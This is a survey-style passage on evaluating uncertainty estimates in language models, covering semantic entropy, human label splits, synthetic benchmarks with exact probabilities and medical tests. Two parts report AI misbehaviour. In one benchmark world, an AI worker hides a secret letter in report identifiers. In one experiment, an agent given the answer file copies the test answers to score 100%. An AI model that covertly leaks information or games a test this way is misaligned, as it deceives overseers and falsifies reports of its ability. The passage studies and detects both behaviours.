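Suppose a model gives a company a 70% chance of defaulting on its debt within a year, and the company defaults. That outcome is consistent with a probability of 40%, 70% or 99%, and nobody can rerun the year to find out which is right. A calibration test can't show whether the 70% was right either, because it checks only averages. If half of the companies given about 70% had a true probability of 50% and the other half 90%, the average would be right even though every individual estimate was wrong.

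Trivia questions raise the same problem. A fully informed person would be certain of the answer, but a model's confidence should depend on what it has learned.

### Do uncertainty methods only measure consistency?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering, meaning that they group similar items without any information about which group is correct. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers that mean the same thing. Graph-based methods use the similarity between every pair of sampled answers to estimate how many distinct meanings the samples contain. In both cases, low uncertainty means that the model's answers are consistent with each other, which can also happen when they are wrong.

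This criticism is clearly right about methods that use only the agreement between samples, but it is less convincing about P(True), where the model judges a single answer. The evidence about P(True) is a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states, in which answers with a high P(True) are separated from those with a low one. But the model computes P(True) from those hidden states, so we should expect some separation whether or not P(True) tracks the truth. Chen and colleagues exempt three kinds of method from their criticism: token-level entropy and perplexity, ensembles of separately trained models, and probes trained on correctness labels.

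Chen and colleagues also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They took the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy and the 10% with the lowest P(True), and divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.080, while two random lists would give about 0.053. They treat this low overlap as a sign that the scores are unreliable, but it also fits poorly with their claim that the methods all do essentially the same thing.

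Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly methods do on confident errors. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same, and inconsistent otherwise. They then computed AUROC separately for the two kinds of error, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
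| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Token probability | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| P(True) | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.899 | 0.740 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.927 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fall to chance, because the researchers selected errors on which the model's sampled answers agree. The other rows are more informative. Token probability and the probes, which Chen and colleagues exempt, also do much worse on these self-consistent errors, so the weakness isn't specific to clustering. The probes still keep more than half of their margin over chance, which supports the position paper's preference for methods that learn from correctness labels.

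A second model can help because different models tend to make different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues raised the AUROC in the last row of the table from 0.792 to 0.847 by adding a probe on a second model's activations.

Larger models may not solve the problem. On SciQ, a set of science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can be highly certain of a false answer even when they have the correct knowledge.

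Chen and colleagues also claim that current evaluation rewards self-consistency, but this is mostly untrue of the benchmarks. AUROC compares uncertainty with correctness labels, so a method loses credit for every confident error, as they acknowledge in their reply to an objection. However, AUROC averages over all the wrong answers. If a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, the two figures for semantic entropy in the table would combine to 0.2 × 0.522 + 0.8 × 0.923 = 0.84. That looks like a good score, even though the method is barely better than chance at detecting a fifth of the errors. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would reveal this. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest computing AUROC on only the most and least uncertain answers.

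Their more serious complaint is that benchmarks lack true uncertainty labels, which even a perfect grader wouldn't provide. They consider the objection that an uncertainty score should describe what the model believes, even if the belief is false, and reply that such a score is useless as a safeguard. Both sides have a point, but the target could instead be the probability that the available information supports. For a fair coin, the right probability of heads is 0.5 however it lands. To test a model against this target, researchers need questions that even a well-informed person couldn't answer with certainty, and a known probability for each answer.

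### Asking a hundred people

When people disagree about an answer, researchers can collect many opinions and use the share of people who chose each answer as the target, much as MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* use counts of Wikipedia passages. The ChaosNLI dataset, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. In most items, the annotator reads a context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

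In one item, the context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty annotators chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither". The original dataset had only five labels for this item, three of them "correct", so it listed "correct" as the answer. A model that gave each of these answers a probability of 0.5 would match the hundred annotators, but an ordinary benchmark would score it as underconfident.

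In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be by imagining a classifier that reproduces the human split on every item in part of ChaosNLI. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%. Its expected calibration error is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a real classifier that was often wrong.

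Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's distribution and the human annotators' distribution on each item. A standard recalibration method cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1), so most of the apparent improvement did not bring the model closer to human opinion. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the usual calibration error but compares confidence with a label drawn at random from the annotators' distribution. The imaginary classifier would then be calibrated, because an option with 60% of the votes would count as right 60% of the time.

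The split among annotators is only an estimate of the split in the population. If the population is evenly divided, the estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with a hundred. The number of annotators needed also depends on the purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on different numbers of labels per item. About 10 labels were enough to get most of the possible improvement in matching the human distributions, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. These figures are for training, and a benchmark that has to distinguish between two good models may need more.

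Adding annotators can't make up for unsuitable instructions. ChaosNLI's annotators had to choose a single category even when they felt uncertain, so an even split could mean that everyone was unsure or that two groups were sure of opposite answers. The instructions also warned that people with low estimated accuracy might lose access to the task, which discourages careless work but might also discourage unusual readings.

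Some disagreement between annotators is error. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI items and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. In 188 items (37.6%), at least one label had no explanation that its own author still accepted. A model that matched the original split of labels would reproduce some of these errors.

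How much annotators disagree also depends on what they are shown. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve with the information in the input. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.7, the best guess is "yes", and it is wrong 30% of the time. Averaging this error over all inputs gives the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes an estimate based on about 50 human labels per image for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. The estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing model, which a correct estimate could not be. The original labels came from a process that began with full-size pictures, but the 50 annotators saw versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so their disagreement reflected how hard the shrunken pictures were for people rather than how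 uncertain the original labels were.

Even ideal annotation would give only the probability that a person chooses a label. That is the right target for a question about how people read a sentence, but polling annotators can't establish the probability that a company will default.

### Estimating real quantities

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoid human opinion in *OpenEstimate* by asking about quantities they can compute from data. They filtered three large datasets, on US health, company funding and salaries, mostly by randomly chosen conditions, to get 178 statistics, many of which had probably never been published. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The model has to give a probability distribution for each figure, such as a normal distribution with a stated mean and standard deviation.

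To put the errors on a common scale, the researchers compared the models with a simple estimate from a few random members of the same group. They summarize the models' knowledge as being worth about five such samples. The figures for o4-mini show how much this varies between subjects:

| Dataset | Share of cases where o4-mini was closer than 5 samples | Closer than 10 samples | Closer than 30 samples |
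| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 74% | 60% | 38% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Salaries | 37% | 22% | 9% |

The stated uncertainty was less reliable. A wide distribution predicted a large error well in the health data, but not necessarily in the other two datasets. The models also tended to overestimate, so the true value fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions more than a quarter of the time. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

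OpenEstimate is harder to pass by memorization than a trivia benchmark, and it gives partial credit for near misses. But each question has only one true value, so the benchmark can't show how wide the model's distribution should have been on that question. It can only test whether the widths are appropriate on average. Renda and colleagues also note that the true values contain some error because they come from finite samples, and that some of the answers may still have appeared in training data.

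### Building a world with known probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented processes to generate outcomes, so their exact probabilities are known. The benchmark, released in October 2026, contains three invented worlds, where the outcomes are whether a paper passes peer review, whether a company defaults, and whether an AI system has leaked a secret.

Each case starts with a hidden state, a full list of facts drawn with known probabilities. A fixed rule turns the hidden state into a yes-or-no outcome. The model then reads a short memo that reveals only some of the facts. Several hidden states can produce the same memo but different outcomes, so the memo leaves the outcome uncertain.

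For a simplified example, take a memo that describes a company with weak cash generation but leaves out its cash reserves. Suppose only three hidden states produce this memo:

| Hidden cash reserves | Probability of this state | Outcome under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | 0.10 | Default |
| Moderate | 0.06 | Default |
| Substantial | 0.04 | No default |

The exact probability of default is the total for the states that lead to default, divided by the total for all the states that produce the memo:

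P(default | memo) = (0.10 + 0.06) / (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.8

The actual worlds work the same way on a larger scale. In the peer-review world, the rule gives a paper a weighted score for eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity, and accepts it if the score is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious technical flaw. The rule also adds a random adjustment that is never in the memo, so the outcome can be uncertain even when the memo lists all eight qualities. This world has 216,513 hidden states, few enough for a computer to sum over.

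The probability has to stay the same when the facts are written as text. Dai and colleagues prove that it does under two conditions. First, the text must depend only on the facts that the memo is supposed to reveal. A gloomier tone for companies that later default, for example, would leak information. Second, a reader must be able to recover all of those facts from the text. Using the same phrase for "weak" and "moderate" cash generation would lose information. The benchmark meets both conditions by using a fixed phrase for each category and printing numbers in fixed positions. Every memo also includes eight irrelevant facts, such as the number of figures in a paper, and the model has to work out that they don't matter.

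Each world has three versions that hide progressively more. Because the probabilities are exact, so are the Bayes errors:

| World | Least hidden | Medium | Most hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Leaked secret | 1.9% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

### A worked case

In the world about leaks, an AI worker files reports on a confidential project. The secret is a single letter, called the tag. Every report has a random 16-letter identifier that other AI agents can see, and in half the cases the worker leaks the tag by writing it into the identifier. The tag's position depends on the type of report. In an error report, for example, it is the thirteenth letter. An auditor who knows roughly what the tag is has to estimate the probability that the worker leaked it.

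In one memo, the identifier of an error report is "bygo-uzdl-bvqu-hrjt", and the auditor knows that the tag is one of the eight letters from a to h. The thirteenth letter of the identifier is h. If the worker leaked the tag, that letter is the tag, so it is h with probability 1/8. If the worker didn't, the letter is random and is h with probability 1/26. A leak and no leak were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a leak is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34, or about 0.765.

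If the auditor has narrowed the tag down to *m* letters and the letter in the relevant position is one of them, the probability of a leak is 26/(26 + *m*). Even when the auditor knows the tag exactly (*m* = 1), the probability is only 26/27, or 0.963, because a random letter can match by accident. If the letter is not one of the *m*, the probability is zero.

The benchmark scores a reported probability *q* against the exact probability *p* by *KL divergence*, the measure that Tomov and colleagues also used. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is:

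KL = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A model that reports 0.90 for the memo above scores 0.765 × log(0.765/0.90) + 0.235 × log(0.235/0.10), or about 0.077 nats.

An ordinary benchmark would have only the outcome. It might use the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the worker did leak the tag, an answer of 0.90 has a loss of 0.105, while the exact answer of 0.765 has a loss of 0.268. The overconfident model would therefore score better in about three quarters of such cases but much worse in the rest, and its average loss over many cases would be higher by 0.077, the KL divergence. With the exact probability, a benchmark can calculate this average difference from a single memo.

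### How models did

A single memo doesn't explain how its world works, so the researchers also gave each model 25 example memos with their outcomes. They tested 16 models on 900 memos per world, using the medium version. Eight were ordinary generative models, and the other eight were decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing text.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models were usually better value for money, making up ten of the fourteen results for which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate. The researchers did not test whether the differences between models were statistically significant. The ranking may also depend on how they handled extreme probabilities. They raised any below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered any above 0.999 to 0.999, because reporting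 0 for something possible would otherwise give an infinite divergence. This changed 1,149 of the 42,300 probabilities, 731 of which came from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

More examples didn't always help. In peer review, raising the number of examples from 0 to 50 cut the KL divergence of the decision model Jev from 0.248 to 0.203, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. The published entropy figures imply that giving every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would score about 0.358. Luna did much better than this with no examples, presumably by relying on general knowledge of peer review, but worse with 50. The paper doesn't explain why, and the effect of examples varied considerably between worlds and between random draws of the data. Luna may have mistaken coincidences in the examples for real patterns.

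### When a score is too good

Knowing the Bayes error lets evaluators recognize a suspiciously high score. Dai and colleagues had an AI agent write a program to predict outcomes from 50 examples. In one condition, they also gave the agent the file of test answers and told it to maximize accuracy on the test set. One of the resulting programs, for credit risk, looked up the answers and scored 100%. The best possible accuracy from the memos alone was 97.5%. Over 500 cases, a program that used only the memos would get a perfect score by luck at most about three times in a million.

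The benchmark can also compute *expected accuracy*, which scores each prediction by its probability of being right instead of checking it against what happened. If the worker in the earlier memo didn't leak the tag, a program that copies the answer "no leak" is marked right, but its expected accuracy on that memo is only 0.235. The program that scored 100% on credit risk had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the 97.5% limit, because it copied unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones.

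By contrast, an agent without the answers worked out the rule about letter positions from 50 examples. Its program had an expected accuracy equal to the limit of 98.1%, but got only 97.8% of the actual outcomes right. An ordinary leaderboard would have ranked the copied answers above this program. The experiment doesn't show how often agents cheat on their own initiative, because the researchers provided the answers and practically invited their use.

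### Testing the measuring tools

Researchers can also use exact probabilities to test the statistics they apply to real data, including *multicalibration error*. A predictor is multicalibrated if, at every level of confidence, its probabilities are right on average within each of many overlapping groups, such as theoretical papers or companies in a recession. Multicalibration error is the largest average gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes in any combination of group and confidence level, weighted by how common the combination is.

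The exact probabilities have a multicalibration error of zero by definition. But when Dai and colleagues estimated this error from observed outcomes, as they would have to with real data, the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried. In peer review, more than 50 groups and ten confidence levels produce hundreds of possible gaps, and chance makes some of them look large. It is like tossing hundreds of fair coins ten times each and reporting the one that looks most biased. The estimate shrinks as the sample grows, but a positive value alone doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated.

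Two common methods of estimating the Bayes error also did poorly. They find the most similar cases in the data and check whether those cases have the same outcome. Even with 4,000 cases, the ranges they estimated often lay entirely above the true value.

A further experiment is relevant to datasets with repeated labels, such as ChaosNLI. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.5, two independent labels will agree half the time, making an uncertain case look unanimous. A predictor can match the observed splits well and still be far from the true probabilities, though this gap narrows with more labels per case.

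### What the exact probabilities leave out

All the memos come from fixed templates, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can extract the same facts from ordinary prose. Memos written by a language model would be more natural, but it would be hard to guarantee that they neither leaked nor lost information. The three worlds are also invented, so a model that estimates acceptance well under an artificial scoring rule may not predict real reviewers' decisions well. Every outcome is yes or no, and the main comparison tests probabilities that models report directly, so it provides no evidence about methods such as semantic entropy on free-text answers.

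Treating the exact probability as the one a model ought to give is also a problem, because it is the right answer for someone who knows all the rules of the world, and the model has seen only 25 examples. In the world about leaks, the memos don't reveal which letter matters. A careful reader who hasn't worked this out should report about 0.5 for every memo, because the worker leaks the tag in half of all cases. On the memo with a true probability of 0.765, that reader's penalty is 0.148 nats, almost twice the penalty for a reader who knows the rule but overconfidently answers 0.90.

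A high KL divergence can therefore mean that a model failed to learn the rules, that it misjudged how much it knew, or both. Researchers could remove the first cause by stating the rules in the prompt, but the task would then mostly test whether the model can calculate a probability.

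## Do results on short factual questions carry over to other subjects and tasks?

Most tests of uncertainty methods still use short factual questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues list the tasks used in 14 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and 2025. Eleven of them used question answering, and ten of those used no other task. Of the other three, two used translation and one used fact verification.

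Researchers were still using the same datasets in 2026. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used CoQA along with questions about news articles and one specialist dataset, emrQA, which asks about medical records.

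### What short, familiar questions hide

A benchmark can barely distinguish some uncertainty methods when the model's answers are as short as the usual one- or two-word reference answers. For a single-token answer, the sequence probability, its length-normalised version and the minimum token probability are equal. For an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the sequence probability is 0.37 while the other two are still 0.99. Results on one-word answers therefore can't show which of these methods would work better on a paragraph.

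The models' training data may also have included old public questions, such as those in TriviaQA (2017) and GSM8K (2021). Suppose a model has memorised half of a 100-question test and answers those 50 questions correctly with almost no uncertainty. It gets 30 of the 50 new questions right, and the uncertainty method's AUROC on all 50 new questions is only 0.60. Every wrong answer is more uncertain than all the memorised ones, so the AUROC for the whole test is (50 × 1 + 30 × 0.60) / 80, or 0.85. This score is high mainly because the memorised answers have such low uncertainty, so it overstates how well the method works on new questions.

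It is unclear how much this inflates published results. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) notes that training data may have included the public medical questions used in the study, but this warning doesn't show how large the effect is. ConfidenceBench avoids the problem by using unpublished questions, and ProbabilityBench by generating new ones.

There is better evidence that strong models now make too few mistakes on some of these datasets for AUROC to be measured precisely. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, GPT-5-mini got 95.6% of 500 CoQA questions right when it reasoned before answering, leaving 22 wrong answers. AUROC averages over the wrong answers, so moving one of them from the most certain position to the most uncertain would raise it by 1/22, or 0.045.

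With 22 wrong answers and 478 right ones, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. This is no smaller than in the earlier example of 100 answers with 25 wrong, because nearly all the extra answers are right.

This may explain an odd result for VPD, a method that prompts the model to divide its confidence among several candidate answers and "none of the above". Combining five responses instead of using one raised VPD's average AUROC from 0.77 to 0.83 over three datasets and four models. But for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, combining responses lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.73. The model made 28 mistakes in each condition, so the fall could plausibly be due to chance.

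Models still make many errors on HotpotQA. GPT-5-mini answered about 62% of its questions correctly, and Qwen3-4B only about 26%. Newer models will probably make fewer errors on it too.

### Multiple-choice questions and UBench

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to cover many subjects because a simple rule can grade the answers. *UBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,978 questions, about 500 from each of 24 public datasets. The questions are divided into language, knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Those on knowledge cover subjects including health, law, finance, politics and history.

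UBench is a multiple-choice test whose options are levels of confidence. The model sees a question with one proposed answer and chooses how likely that answer is to be right from ten intervals (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). If the fado question came with the answer "Spain", a well-informed model should choose 0–10%. The researchers then convert each interval to its midpoint. Some source datasets didn't include wrong answers, so GPT-4 wrote plausible ones and people checked them.

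This design gives nearly certain labels, apart from any errors in the original datasets. However, the model judges answers it did not write. Recognising that "Portugal" is right may be easier than coming up with it, and a model's confidence in someone else's answer may differ from its confidence in its own. UBench also can't test semantic entropy in its usual form, because there are no free-text answers to group.

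Wang and colleagues ranked 20 models by the average of four calibration measures, where lower is better. GPT-4o came first with 25.9 and ChatGLM3-6B last with 40.7. Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest expected calibration error (13.0%, against 13.6% for GPT-4o) but came sixth overall, partly because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger in its worst confidence range. Larger models were not consistently better, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.1 and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 34.6.

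All four measures concern calibration, so the ranking doesn't show how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. If half of the proposed answers are right, a model that chose 50–60% every time would have an expected calibration error of 5%, lower than that of any of the 20 models.

Model settings also affect calibration. In a test on a fifth of the questions, raising the temperature from almost 0 to 2 increased GPT-4's average calibration error from 26.8 to 36.2 but reduced GLM4-9B's from 30.1 to 21.1. Which of the two appears better calibrated therefore depends on the temperature.

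Wang and colleagues also report that their interval prompt usually produced better calibration than four existing methods. For Llama-3-8B on Cosmos QA, a set of reading questions, the interval prompt had an expected calibration error of 7.5%, compared with 19.8% for the best alternative. But that alternative has the model choose an answer and then state its confidence, whereas UBench supplies the answer. The two figures are based on confidence in different answers, so they don't show that intervals are a better way to ask for confidence.

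### How the ranking of methods changes with the task

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on question answering, code and text with exact constraints, and combined the results into ratings like those used in chess. The best methods differed between tasks. Simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering, and P(True) did not stand out on any task. Giving more weight to the tokens that matter most for meaning usually made the results worse.

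They also conclude that correcting for length was harmful in practically every setting except perturbation tests, but their results on question answering are more mixed. When several model judges graded the answers, length-normalised semantic entropy was among the top three methods in 56% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the version without the correction. The correction did seem to hurt sequence probability. Testing the correction separately for each method is probably safer than adopting or rejecting it everywhere.

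Results also depend on the type of model. Every method did poorly on base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and random scores received a relatively high rating. A benchmark that averages results from base and instruction-tuned models can hide this.

Wang and Zhang considered only black-box methods, which use a model's responses but not its token probabilities or activations. No method was best everywhere, as these AUROC values, averaged over four models, show:

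| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPD, five responses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DiNCo | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

SteerConf asks the same question with prompts that encourage more or less confidence, and checks whether the answer and the stated confidence stay stable. DiNCo lowers the confidence in an answer if the model is also confident in rival answers, then combines the result with agreement between samples. Each of the top three methods led on one dataset, but the gaps between them were small. Semantic entropy trailed all three on every dataset, so the choice of method still matters.

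The ranking of the methods depended on the model more than the averages suggest. On TriviaQA, SteerConf's AUROC was higher than VPD's for Qwen3-4B (0.89 against 0.83) but lower for GPT-5-mini (0.77 against 0.86). The methods' prompts also led to different answers. Qwen3-4B got 53% of the questions right with VPD and 45% with SteerConf, so the two methods' confidence scores were tested on different mistakes.

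On the multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, methods that use the list of options had a clearer advantage, probably because it is easier to compare an answer with the alternatives when the question lists them. So success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to questions where the model has to generate the alternatives itself.

Ou and colleagues agree that how well a method works depends on the task and on whether the model reasons before it answers. But they found that two graph-based methods, Deg and EigV, which compare every pair of sampled answers, did best overall. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, the same two methods had average AUROCs of 0.78, behind SteerConf and the five-response version of VPD, both at 0.83. The two studies tested different sets of methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

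### Unanswerable questions and damaged text

Uncertainty should also be high when a question has no known answer. *Out-of-distribution* tests check whether uncertainty scores are higher for questions unlike those a model can be expected to handle than for ordinary ones. Ielanskyi and colleagues used questions whose answers are unknown or controversial, as well as SQuAD2.0 questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Each question is labeled as ordinary or out-of-distribution, so nobody has to grade the model's answers, but the labels can be wrong, as with the SQuAD2.0 question about Bahrain.

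*Perturbation* tests damage the input by a known amount. Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled some of the words in the passages that accompany CoQA and SQuAD2.0 questions, and measured whether uncertainty rose with the share of words shuffled. The results differed noticeably from those on other tasks. Length normalisation helped, and answer length alone strongly predicted the share of words shuffled. Models may write more when a passage is garbled, but the researchers leave the cause open.

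A good uncertainty score may not rise much in this test. If the question asks for a name that is still in the shuffled passage, the model may answer correctly, and low uncertainty would be justified. The test measures whether a score responds to damage to the passage, which is related to detecting wrong answers but not the same.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 methods detect wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o mini when the prompt changes but the right answer stays the same. Adding one or two typos or earlier chat messages, even on an unrelated subject, had little effect on most methods. Instructions that encourage a model to sound confident made detection worse. The methods also worked less well on long answers than on short ones.

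Moving to a new kind of question caused a larger problem for choosing a cut-off. A system that rejects uncertain answers needs one, and its developers usually set it using questions with known answers. Bakman and colleagues chose cut-offs intended to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share on TriviaQA was from the target, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. These are the errors for Llama-3-8B:

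| Method | Cut-offs set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

P(True) missed its targets by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the cut-offs came from other TriviaQA questions, and by 25.5 points when they came from mathematics problems. Verbalised confidence was unreliable even when the cut-offs came from the same dataset, probably because models output only a few different confidence values, which leaves few cut-offs to choose from.

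Fifteen of the 19 methods, though not semantic entropy, had an error above 0.10 in at least one of the settings tested on TriviaQA. AUROC can't reveal this weakness because it doesn't use a cut-off. The size of the problem also depends on the model. For GPT-4o mini, semantic entropy's error was slightly smaller with cut-offs from GSM8K (0.045) than with cut-offs from TriviaQA itself (0.060). The results cover only two models, neither of them recent, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

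### Medical questions with missing information

Medicine is a useful test because doctors often have to act on incomplete information, while examination questions nearly always contain a right answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a dataset based on Indian medical entrance examinations. In one experiment, they added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. The abstract reports that accuracy fell as the warnings became stronger, but the results show almost no fall. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, stayed between 82% and 84%.

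Confidence barely changed either, which the paper treats as a failure to recognise uncertainty. That seems too harsh, because the clinical facts were the same in every version. If a question contains everything needed to answer it, a model can reasonably ignore a generic warning that information may be missing.

The second experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing this option counted as right. The figures for Llama-3-8B are inconsistent, since its confident errors outnumber all its errors, but these are the results for the other four models:

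| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis more often than the other three models, but it made by far the fewest high-confidence errors. It would rank last on a benchmark that counted only refusals and first on one that counted confident errors.

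The wording of the new option, "insufficient information", is also a problem, because removing the right answer from the list doesn't remove any information about the patient. A doctor who knows the diagnosis would want to choose "none of these" and might reject the new option as false.

Afrasyab used the more accurate wording "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that such an option might apply. On MedMCQA, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% to 81% for the four models in the table. The models, wording and instructions all differ between the studies, so newer models alone may not explain the improvement.

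When the right option was removed from questions in MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing questions, the same four models picked a wrong answer in only 6% to 18% of cases. With the right option included, their accuracy was 92% to 96% on 100 questions, which leaves four to eight mistakes per model, far too few for a useful AUROC. Removing the right option makes it possible to test something new with a saturated dataset, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that remembers the right answer will more easily notice that it is missing.

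Afrasyab also tested models on a more realistic task, deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A good response would point out the missing text, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the share of overconfident responses ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own responses overconfident, but the average among the other three judges was 30%.

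Some deletions removed nothing important. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened prompts and found 14 still answerable. Experts also disagreed about what counts as suitable uncertainty. On a sample of 50 responses, two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, while the four model judges had approval rates between 66% and 84%. Open conversations are closer to medical practice than examination questions are, but their labels are much less certain.

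Both medical studies compare how models behave, but neither tests which uncertainty method works best. Zhu and colleagues do compare methods on medical records, but answering emrQA questions requires finding information in a record, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

### Law, other languages and agents

The two method comparisons from 2026, by Wang and Zhang and by Ou and colleagues, use only English datasets, none of which is devoted to law or requires a model to carry out a series of actions. UBench includes legal questions, but the model only rates a proposed answer to each. A legal argument can cite a real case and still misstate what the court decided, and a confidence rating for a short answer can't show whether a method would detect this kind of error.

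Agents add another difficulty because a wrong action early on can spoil every later step, even if each is sensible given what came before. A benchmark that records only whether the whole task succeeded doesn't show whether a high uncertainty score appeared at the step that caused the failure or only afterwards, when it was too late to help. *ReDAct* shows that researchers do use uncertainty in such systems, but a method's rank on TriviaQA is weak evidence that it will flag a wrong action in time to prevent a failure.

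## How can uncertainty be tested within a long answer?

A long answer is usually right in some places and wrong in others. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 500 biographies, and 72% of the claims were right. Answers in the study contained about 25 claims each, so a typical biography had around seven errors. If each biography were graded as a whole, nearly all would be graded wrong, leaving almost no right answers to compare them with when calculating AUROC. A single uncertainty score for the whole biography wouldn't help a reader much either, because it can't show which claims to check.

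Scores for individual claims are more useful than a single score for the whole answer. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the less certain half of the claims, the share that were correct rose from 72% to about 90%. But for every 100 claims, this removes about 27 correct ones along with 23 wrong ones.

### Splitting and checking

To test such scores, researchers usually have a language model split the answer into claims, then check each claim with a model judge, a reference text or a web search. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to split the answers and to compare each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. Gemini was also one of the five models in the study, so it checked its own answers as well as those of the other four.

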